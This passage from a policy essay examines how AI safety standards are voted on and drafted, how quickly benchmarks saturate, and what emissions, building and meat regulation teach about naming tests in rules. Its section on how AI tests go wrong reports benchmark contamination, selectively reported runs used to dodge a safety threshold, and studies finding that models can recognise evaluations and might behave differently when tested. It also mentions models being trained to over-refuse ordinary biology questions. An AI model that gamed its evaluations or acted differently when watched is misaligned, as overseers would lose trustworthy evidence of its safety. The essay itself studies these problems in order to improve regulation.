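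Suppose 14 of these countries want to name a virology benchmark, 12 want a laboratory trial, and six would accept either. A draft that names the benchmark gets 20 votes in favour and 12 against, so it fails. A draft that names the laboratory trial also fails, with 14 against. If the draft instead requires each provider to choose a suitable test and document its reasons, all 32 can vote for it, because each country's companies can keep using the test their country prefers. This text was no country's first choice, and every country on the committee may think a named test would be better.

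The procedure also offers documents that are easier to pass:

| Document | Votes needed to publish | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | Yes |
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour | Yes |
| Publicly Available Specification | A simple majority of participating members' votes | Yes |
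| Technical Report | A simple majority of participating members' votes | No |

With 20 votes out of 32, the virology benchmark would fall just short as a Technical Specification but would pass as a Publicly Available Specification. Committees may use a Publicly Available Specification to meet an urgent market need, and it can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. It lasts six years at most. ISO/IEC allow competing specifications, so the supporters of the laboratory trial could try to publish their own. However, these documents have less authority than a full standard. In the EU, for instance, only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard and carry the presumption of conformity.

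CEN and CENELEC have their own voting rules but also depend on consensus and national votes. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes the difficulty this creates for the AI Act's rules on biased data. Even engineers disagree about what bias means, and Davis and Schmidt observe that the documents available when they wrote avoided addressing the dispute directly. A committee could settle the matter itself, but critics argue that it lacks the legitimacy to do so. It could instead seek consensus among groups with different interests, but Davis and Schmidt think this may be impossible while the technical methods are unsettled. They see a risk that the standards will be either too vague to help or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems.

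This argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. People disagree about what fairness requires, but hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help with biological weapons. The disagreement about dangerous capabilities is mostly over how to measure them, which evidence can in principle resolve. But a committee has to vote before the evidence is complete, so for now the standard may still leave out named tests.

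Committees can also reach agreement by including every member's preferred tests or metrics. This may partly explain the length of CEN's computer vision draft, which has 39 subclauses of metrics. Adding a metric takes little extra work because a provider can often calculate several from the same set of results. The same compromise would work badly for dangerous-capability evaluations, because including every member's preferred test could oblige a company to run several trials lasting weeks each.

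### The fairness argument

Members who oppose a named test can also appeal to fair competition. The Commission's standardisation request for the AI Act makes a similar connection, linking neutral, performance-based standards to equal conditions of competition. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A named test belongs to somebody, possibly a company or consortium that also sells AI models.
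2. The test may suit one design of model better than another.
3. Running the test costs money, and a small firm has fewer sales to spread the cost over.
4. Once a standard requires the test, its owner has a monopoly and can charge accordingly.
5. A standard should therefore state the performance required and let each company decide how to demonstrate it.

The objection about ownership is strong when the owner is a competitor. If OpenAI owned the compulsory test, it would see each revision before its rivals and could prepare its models for it. The objection is much weaker against a test from a public body or a non-profit like SecureBio. Standards drafters have not always applied it strictly, since CEN's vision draft includes two metrics that depend on a network from Google.

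Those two metrics also show how a test can suit one design. They rate images using features that Inception learned from its training data, so an image generator trained on similar pictures could have an advantage over an equally good one trained on different pictures. In a safety test, though, unequal results may be what the public needs to know. If one kind of model gives more help with weapons than another, a good test should put it at a disadvantage. A test is unfair if it penalises a model for something irrelevant, such as handling the format of the questions badly.

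Cost matters a lot to a small company that sells hiring software under EN 18286. It matters much less for dangerous-capability evaluations, because the developers of the most capable models spend so much on training that even a long laboratory trial would be a minor expense. A standard that leaves the choice of test open does not always save a small firm money, either. The firm has to design and defend its own test plan, and using a fixed benchmark could well be cheaper.

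The Directives only partly control the risk of a paid monopoly. An outside document has to be available on fair and reasonable terms, but ISO/IEC don't set a price, and they leave negotiations over patent licences entirely to the parties. It is a little odd for standards bodies to worry about such monopolies, because they charge for many of their own documents, including ones that companies need to comply with the law.

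Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would not justify the current standards. A performance-based standard would state a result, such as the maximum help a model may give with a dangerous task, and accept any sound method of demonstrating it. The draft of EN 18286 states no such result. Public ownership of a test, or a clause that accepts an equivalent one, would also address the concerns about ownership and price without leaving the test out.

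### Who benefits from vague wording

Critics of the fairness argument reply that vague standards favour large companies. A company that has to decide for itself which tests are suitable needs lawyers and specialists to make and defend that decision, and a large company already employs them. Its practices may also become the "generally acknowledged state of the art" that the European risk management draft asks everyone to consider. A large company can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings, where they help write the standards they will later interpret.

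Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint concerned JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes the AI standards. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the group described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. It also wanted consultants to disclose their clients, since an expert who appears independent may be representing a company.

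The public can't easily check the charge of domination. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations in 2025, the Commission's staff said they had no documents showing them. The staff also didn't directly receive the agendas and minutes of the committee's working groups. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on how they helped small companies and civil society take part, but without a public list of the experts' employers, outsiders can't tell whether those efforts are working. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked the Commission how it ensures that the process is transparent and inclusive.

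The Commission monitors the committee closely. At the time of its reply, it had seven officials registered as observers, who attend meetings and explain the law but don't vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. But the Commission regards standardisation as a "private, independently operating activity" and says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the correct procedure and meets the legal requirements. It can refuse to cite a standard whose testing clause is too weak, but it can't add a test to the clause.

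The critics are probably right that vague wording isn't neutral between large and small companies. But their complaint doesn't establish that large companies have used their position in JTC 21 to keep the wording vague. The voting example gives a simpler explanation, in which national bodies that honestly disagree about tests end up with the same vague text. If large companies do dominate the committee, that is also a reason to hesitate before letting it name a test, because they could push for one that their own models pass.

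## How long standards take and how long evaluations last

Even if a committee agreed on a test, there would be a practical objection to naming it in a standard. Standards take years to write and stay in place for years, while AI models can outgrow a benchmark in months. The test could be obsolete before any company had to run it, whereas a general duty to test would still make sense. This argument depends on how long standards take to write and how long tests stay useful, and there are figures for both.

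### The ISO and IEC timetable

ISO/IEC take an international standard through seven stages, the first of them optional:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | The committee explores a subject that may not be ready | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No set length |
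| Committee | National bodies comment on one or more drafts | 8 to 16 weeks per draft, though the chair can omit the stage |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks, or none if the enquiry leads to no technical changes |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish the standard | Up to 6 weeks |

Voting and consultation take 38 weeks with one committee draft and the default periods, not counting the time spent writing the text and answering comments. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, but may grant one extension of up to 12 months. Sending out the final draft, voting on it and publishing it can take another 24 weeks. A project could therefore last nearly four and a half years under these rules.

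The 36 months don't include the time laboratories spend trying out a method to see whether their results agree. The allowance is sensible, because a test that gives different results in different laboratories is a poor basis for a rule. But it means a committee that checks its test carefully could take longer than 36 months.

However, a committee doesn't have to choose its test at the start. It could write the rest of the standard first and add the test just before the enquiry. If the draft passed and needed no technical changes, the standard could be published 18 weeks after voting opened. If the committee made technical changes and everyone used all the time the rules allow, publication would take 52 weeks. The final draft is the committee's last chance to replace the test, because ISO/IEC accept no technical changes after that.

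Each published standard has a stability date, and users can expect the text to stay the same until then. For a first edition, this date can be at most five years away. Before that date, the committee reviews the standard and decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years, and a standard can be confirmed any number of times. A standard that named a benchmark in 2026 could therefore keep it until 2043 with a single confirmation, although the committee should consider in its review whether the document has become outdated.

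These are maximum periods, and a committee can start a revision at any time, even while the first edition is still at the enquiry stage. But a revision goes through drafting and voting much like a new standard. The quicker procedures would not help with a saturated benchmark. ISO/IEC issue corrections for errors, not for outdated information, and a clarification can't change a requirement. An amendment changes only part of a standard but needs the same votes, and a third amendment triggers a new edition. ISO/IEC also allow special arrangements, such as a maintenance agency, for documents that need frequent changes.

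### The record of the first AI standards

ISO/IEC (2022) published ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the basic terms and concepts of AI, on 19 July 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later. An amendment will add terms for generative AI, and the German project listing, DIN's *Information technology*, dates the start of that work to 24 May 2024. The European version reached the end of its enquiry in November 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists its planned publication date as 17 March 2027. If it meets that date, the amendment will have taken almost three years and will appear more than four years after ChatGPT. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, according to DIN.

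ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing machine learning systems, also dates from 2022 and needed an amendment on generative AI. The committee draft went out in October 2024 (ISO/IEC, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 1*). The next draft, BSI's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), followed ten months later, in August 2025.

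Other AI standards are younger. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* dates the first edition of ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, to February 2023; ISO/IEC 42001 to December 2023; and TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, to September 2025. Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026, and BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that the requirements did not change, so a company that buys the 2026 edition gets the requirements from 2023. Under the five-year limit for a first edition, the international committee would have to review ISO/IEC 42001 by the end of 2028.

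The committee is active, with 45 published standards according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. It may have felt little urgency about definitions, because a missing one rarely stops anyone from selling a product. A committee with a saturated safety test in its standard would have more reason to hurry, but nothing in this record suggests that it could replace the test within a year through the ordinary process.

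### The European timetable

Only a European standard can give a company the presumption of conformity, so delays in Europe have direct legal effects. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament.

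CEN and CENELEC gave their reasons in a presentation to the Council of the EU. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined the committee were new to drafting standards. The original schedule was also optimistic. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* breaks down the time that a harmonised standard takes, using 2024 data:

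| Phase | Average time | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | 1.7 years | The Commission |
| Drafting | 3.1 years, or 4.4 if the standard builds on ISO/IEC work | CEN and CENELEC, with reviews by the Commission's consultants |
| Submitting the standard and citing it | 1.2 years | Mainly the Commission |

The whole process takes 6.1 years on average, according to the Commission's evaluation. For AI, the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months for drafting that usually takes more than three years.

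CEN and CENELEC published this breakdown after a parliamentary debate in which speakers mentioned an average of eight years. They blame much of the delay on the Commission's procedures, and drafting does account for only about half of the total. But standards that need no Commission checks still take about 2.6 years to draft, so removing the checks would not make the process fast.

The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps run, reported that CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request on 30 September 2025, as part of exceptional measures. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. The request covers high-risk systems, so a new European standard on dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models would have had to wait.

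The fast track came two weeks later. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote that normally follows. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS in *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

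When a draft takes the fast track and skips the formal vote, the committee leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the draft named a benchmark and a national body pointed out during the enquiry that the benchmark had saturated, the committee could still publish the standard with that benchmark in it.

EN 18286 had to go to a formal vote because it failed its enquiry in January 2026. Too few national members voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports 1,288 comments and a five-day meeting in London in March on requests to reconsider the proposed responses. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it took effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited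 it in the Official Journal.

EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation. That was well past the deadline, but nearly a year faster than the average for drafting and citation combined. The standard covers management procedures, and its October 2025 draft needed a second vote even though it named no tests. A compulsory benchmark would probably have given national bodies more to object to.

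Work on accuracy, the subject where specific tests would be most natural, is further behind. In February 2026 the committee had a draft covering both accuracy and robustness, which was almost ready for the Commission to review before the enquiry. On 4 August, CEN-CENELEC began a separate project for accuracy. The first high-risk duties apply 16 months later, about half the usual drafting time even for a standard that needs no Commission checks. The committee can presumably reuse some of its earlier text.

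### Postponement and reform

EU lawmakers responded to the delays by postponing the duties for high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of these duties were due to apply. Those first duties, which cover uses such as hiring and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

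The delay gives companies time to see the standards before they have to comply. But if the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 had included a benchmark, then with the delay, more than two years would have passed before the result mattered for any high-risk duty.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole standards system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the changes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, a fallback for when standards are not ready. It would let companies use interim documents to support claims of conformity before the full standard is finished. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside organisations, which could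 make it possible to use a test that a research group already maintains.

The proposal would also make secret tests harder to include, because the Commission wants standards developed under EU law to be freely available in public repositories, in line with the court rulings on access. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council must still examine the proposal. The four-year average is the Commission's estimate for its own reform, and it would still be a long time in AI testing.

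### How quickly models outgrow tests

Some of the best-known tests have gone from almost unsolved to almost solved in well under two years. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When its Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). Epoch had revised the tier by then, so the two scores may not cover exactly the same problems, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

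When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes both results and the model's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) had put OpenAI's o3 at 3% on that test.

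| Test | Early score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | 97.6% | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | Under 1% | 100% | 8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% | 70.3% | 8 |

FrontierMath Tier 4 illustrates how quickly an evaluation named in a standard can become outdated, although a mathematics test would not belong in a standard on quality management. If the committee had included it in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the test would have been only three months old. Epoch declared it saturated the month before the Commission cited the standard, and more than a year before the high-risk duties began.

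Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that how long a test lasts depends on the setup. Astra can't score any higher on the adapted setup, but the standard setup still separates the leading models. Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, compared with Astra's 70%. A committee that fixed the standard setup would therefore get a longer-lasting test. For a dangerous capability, however, that would be a mistake, because people misusing a model can adapt their setup too, and the standard would keep recording 70% for a model they could get to 100%.

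These are also a few famous tests that developers compete to do well on. Most of the multiple-choice biology tests that Epoch AI reviewed saturated quickly, but other tests may last longer. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, so few novices completed the core tasks that a later trial with the same tasks could still record a large improvement. However, each trial takes months and needs a new group of participants.

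Methods of calculation last even longer. A formula such as F1 or intersection over union doesn't become obsolete when models improve, although a particular set of images may become too easy. This may help explain why CEN's computer vision draft contains so many metrics but leaves the images to the provider. It also suggests putting the formulas in the standard, which is slow to revise, and the test items in something that can be updated faster.

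### A simple model of a test's useful life

A small calculation shows how these times interact. It is an illustration and not a forecast. It uses three quantities, all in months:

- D is the time from choosing a test to the standard's entry into force.
- R is the time from entry into force until a revision replaces the test.
- L is the time from choosing the test until it stops being informative.

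The test is useful from the month the standard takes effect until month L, so it has L − D useful months. Dividing this by R gives the useful share of the standard's life. The share can't be less than 0 or more than 1:

useful share = min(1, max(0, (L − D) / R))

| Case | L | D | R | (L − D) / R | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived test, slow standard | 14 | 24 | 60 | −0.17 | 0 |
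| Longer-lived test, slow standard | 36 | 24 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short-lived test, fast standard | 14 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, L is the 14 months that FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted, and R is the five-year limit for a first edition. The test stops being useful ten months before the standard takes effect. In the second case, the test is useful for one year out of five. In the third case, the same short-lived test is useful the whole time because the committee adopts it within two months and replaces it a year later. The vote on a Publicly Available Specification takes eight weeks, so even ISO and IEC might come close to adopting a test in two months if the test already existed.

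Quick adoption matters more than frequent revision when a test is short-lived. If a test lasts 14 months (L) and takes 24 months to adopt (D), revising the standard every year doesn't help, because each new test will also expire before it takes effect. If L is 36 and D is 24, yearly revision raises the useful share from 0.2 to 1, but the committee would need to start preparing the next test long before it retired the current one.

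The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what the Commission's reform could achieve. Cutting D by a third, the same proportion as the cut from six years to four, would reduce it from 24 months to 16. With R at 60 months, the test that lasts 36 months would then be useful for a third of the standard's life, up from a fifth. The 14-month test would still be useful for none of it.

In the model, a test is fully informative until month L and worthless afterwards, whereas real tests become less informative gradually. L also stays the same in the model when a test becomes compulsory, although companies may then train their AI models for it. L depends on which AI models the standard covers, too. A benchmark that no longer distinguishes between the leading ones may still work for smaller ones, which is useful if the standard applies to every developer in the market.

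### Why a high score can be the point

A test meant to rank models is finished once they score near the top, as this section has assumed so far, but a test for danger may still be useful. The earlier level 5 rule sets a threshold of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and a developer whose model scores 95% has to add safeguards. If every leading model scores 95%, the rule still serves its purpose, because every leading developer has to add safeguards.

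This objection defeats the durability argument in its simplest form. A threshold can remain useful long after the benchmark's scores no longer distinguish the best models. It can also flag smaller and cheaper models as they improve, and those may become the larger worry if many more people can run them. A threshold used as an alarm lasts until a score above it is no longer good evidence of danger, which may be much later than saturation.

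The alarm could also come before the real danger, because Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that a model can score above 22.1% without helping novices much in the laboratory. A committee might reasonably accept some false alarms in exchange for an early warning. But if the alarm had been wrong for years, developers would have good reason to ignore it. Saturation would make this worse because the score could no longer rise as the danger grew.

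Slow drafting still does some harm. OpenAI's o3 already scored above 22.1% in 2025. If a standard with that threshold had taken effect alongside EN 18286 in October 2026, it would have applied from the first day to o3, an old model by then, and presumably to every leading model. The safeguards would still have been worth having, but the public would have had no advance warning. At that point, the committee could have required safeguards for all leading models without the test.

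Saturation does spoil several other uses of a danger test. Regulators could no longer use the scores to tell which of two leading models was more dangerous, or whether this year's model was more dangerous than last year's. A rule might also require basic safeguards at 22.1% and much stricter security at some higher level of danger, but if most models already score above 95%, the scale has hardly any room for the second threshold.

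Tests that compare the same model with and without safeguards stay useful for longer. If a model scores 95% without safeguards and 10% with them, the test still shows that the safeguards block most of the questions, even though the first score is close to the maximum. It doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against someone trying to get round them.

The most serious loss when an evaluation saturates is that developers can no longer use it as evidence that a model is safe. A low score, if the developer tested the model properly, is evidence that the model can't give much help with a weapon. Once the score is high, the developer may still believe that its model is safe, perhaps because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, but it needs a harder test to support that belief. If the standard names only the saturated test, the developer has to choose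 the harder one itself, as it would if the standard named none.

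## What happens when a rule names its test, and when it does not

A test can saturate even when every developer is honest. But once a rule names a test, companies know exactly what they have to pass, and some will prepare for the test instead of fixing the problem it is meant to detect. If the rule names no test, companies largely judge their own products, and a bad product can go unnoticed for years. Both failures have happened in other industries.

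### How Volkswagen passed the emissions test

Car emissions rules are at level 5. They prescribe a test and a maximum result, and let the carmaker decide how to build a car that passes. The best-known failure of such a rule involved nitrogen oxides (NOx), air pollutants that diesel engines produce.

From 1990 the EU measured car emissions with the New European Driving Cycle, which the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes. A technician put the car on rollers in a laboratory, at a set temperature and humidity, and ran it through the same 20-minute pattern of speeds every time. The US had its own laboratory cycle.

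A fixed cycle lets regulators compare cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen installed software that checked whether the car was being tested and, if it was, turned the emissions controls fully on. The controls were less effective in normal driving. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), counts about 590,000 such vehicles in the US, and Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide.

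The official test could not expose the software, because the cars passed it. The evidence came from a small outside study. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for it, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. A state laboratory also ran two of the cars through the official cycle.

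| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under half the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times on hilly roads | Not tested |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, but the gap between road and laboratory emissions was large. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

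When several European governments retested diesel cars, including other carmakers' models, nearly all the recent ones were well over the NOx limits on the road, some by more than ten times. Official carbon dioxide figures had also become less accurate, partly because manufacturers exploited loose laboratory rules, such as those on tyre pressure and test weight. Between 2001 and 2016, the official figures for new cars fell by almost 31%, while emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

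Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes a similar American case from the 1990s, in which makers of truck engines programmed their engines to pass the EPA's test and then pollute more on the open road. The companies denied using illegal devices, but settled.

The EU responded by replacing its laboratory cycle and adding a test on public roads with portable instruments. Diesel cars had emitted an average of around 800 mg/km of NOx under one earlier standard and 450 mg/km under the next. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed the road test, which had a limit of 168 mg/km. An average isn't strictly comparable with a limit, but manufacturers also had to fit better exhaust treatment to pass, so the improvement was probably real.

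The road test has gaps as well. It doesn't cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7 °C, and the European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might tune cars to its conditions. The EU therefore also requires checks on cars already in use.

The Volkswagen emissions case is a good argument against relying on one predictable test, but it gives little support for leaving tests out of rules. Without a numerical limit, nobody could have said that a car was 15 times over it. The cars met that limit in the laboratory, so regulators also needed the separate legal ban on "defeat devices", which applied however the software worked.

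### How AI tests go wrong

One AI counterpart is contamination, in which test questions and their answers get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 40% of a benchmark's questions but has also memorised the answers to 30% of them, which are no easier than the rest. It will score 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 58%. Its score should fall to about 40% on new questions of equal difficulty.

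Contamination raises a model's score, which makes the model look better on a test of skill but more dangerous on a dangerous-capability evaluation. A developer subject to the level 5 rule in the virology example would therefore want to keep the questions out of its training data, unless it used them to train the model to refuse or fail.

Selective reporting can help a developer whether it wants a high score or a low one. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

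Choosing the best of 27 versions is ordinary product development, but publishing its score without retesting it is misleading, because the score probably reflects luck as well as quality. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average.

The same trick works against a safety threshold, such as the 22.1% in the level 5 rule. Suppose a model's true average is 24%, and chance moves each result by a standard deviation of two points. A single run has about a 17% chance of scoring below the threshold. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score has a 61% chance of avoiding the rule, if the runs are independent. A rule can prevent this by requiring developers to report every run.

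Some companies also had more of Chatbot Arena's data to train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that even limited extra data could bring relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a set of test questions like those Arena users ask. Much of that gain came from fitting the model to the Arena rather than from general improvement.

Models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in six models. At the best layer of each model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random evaluation prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

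Models' ability to recognize tests seems to grow with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it followed a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor always multiplies the measured ability by the same amount. The models studied included the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and they are a narrow basis for predicting the ability of today's models. But *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, could identify alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose.

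Volkswagen's software detected the test and then changed how the car ran. The probe results are weak evidence that a model can detect a test, because a probe may pick up differences in wording that don't affect the model's behaviour. They are not evidence that the model then behaves differently. It would still be unwise to assume that this never happens in a safety test, and a developer might not notice if it did.

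A test may not measure the right thing even when it is uncontaminated and the result is honest. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to the paper, weak links between test tasks and the ability in question can lead to scientific claims and policies that lack good evidence. It provides a checklist to help people who build benchmarks address this problem.

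*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two older ideas to examine 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability should agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities should not agree too closely. The virology benchmark may lack convergent validity, because its results and those of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial support different conclusions. A rule-writer therefore can't assume that a high score predicts success in a laboratory.

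A valid test can also be too narrow. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese, gives the example of American medicine bottles. Regulators required bottles that children couldn't open, but many adults also struggled to open them and so left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A rule that tests AI models only for dangerous answers could similarly encourage developers to make models refuse ordinary biology questions. China's test for excessive refusals guards against this.

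### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand tried the opposite approach with its Building Act 1991, which replaced detailed prescriptions with a performance-based code that stated only the results a building must achieve. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), Peter May studied what followed.

The code had a performance standard for moisture, E2, which very many buildings failed to meet, according to Courts of New Zealand's *North Shore City Council v The Attorney General*. But the code gave little detail on how to keep water out, and builders had no approved methods for doing so. An owner could have a building certified by the local council or by a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept.

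Builders began to use new kinds of cladding, often over timber frames. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, adds that a 1995 change to another standard allowed untreated pine in those frames. Water got behind the cladding, often could not drain or dry out, and rotted the wood. According to May, neither the councils nor the certifiers could judge how the new systems would perform. Many certifiers were poorly trained, and developers could choose a lenient council or certifier, which produced a race to the bottom.

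The symptoms appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national crisis only in 2002. Mosley cites cost estimates ranging from NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings to NZ$23 billion for 89,000. Systemic defects in a complex of 61 Auckland townhouses, built around 2000, did not come to light until 2024. Some of its timber had decayed so badly that parts of the structure were unsafe.

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) notes that many people consider this the textbook example of how not to write performance-based rules. May is more cautious. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive codes. He thinks New Zealand's buildings would probably have leaked under its old code too, but somebody would very likely have dealt with the problem before it became a crisis. Mosley also blames poor training, including the government's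 decision to drop an apprenticeship scheme.

New Zealand kept the performance-based approach in 2004 but made it more conservative. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the reforms, argues that the 1991 change displaced the institutions through which the industry had pooled its knowledge. Under the old system, builders made small changes, saw which ones failed and put the lessons into the standards. A named AI test can partly serve the same purpose by recording what experts have learned about where models fail. If each company designs its own test, it may never learn what other companies found.

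### A process rule for meat

New Zealand's code at least stated a result, whereas EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly require a process. Researchers call this approach management-based regulation. American meat inspectors have used a version of it since 1997. May explains that each plant identifies the points where contamination could occur, sets its own limits for them and monitors the results.

Under the rules, government inspectors take samples for Salmonella, government laboratories test them, and the plant has to meet an enforceable standard. For E. coli, the plant does its own testing and compares the results with criteria that the government can't enforce. In May's account, inspectors in effect check that the plant is testing for E. coli but don't check the results.

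A ConAgra beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak. May attributes the lapse to inspectors' failure to act, so an enforceable E. coli standard might not have prevented it. The government also had a good reason to treat Salmonella differently, because scientists had enough data to set a limit for it but not for E. coli.

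The draft of EN 18286 resembles the E. coli half of this system because the provider chooses its own tests and pass marks. The Salmonella half suggests that a regulator can add a named test to a process rule wherever the science is good enough, even if other risks still lack one.

### When a rule can leave out the test

Car emissions limits and New Zealand's building code are both performance-based, but they differ in how results are checked. Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that a performance-based rule "can only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes".

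He had helped to organise the evidence for this view more than a decade earlier. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) reports on a workshop with researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies. Many participants agreed that performance standards work well when regulators can measure and verify performance. But Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none. Most of what people know comes from expert opinion and case studies, and the famous cases are mostly failures, because successes attract less attention.

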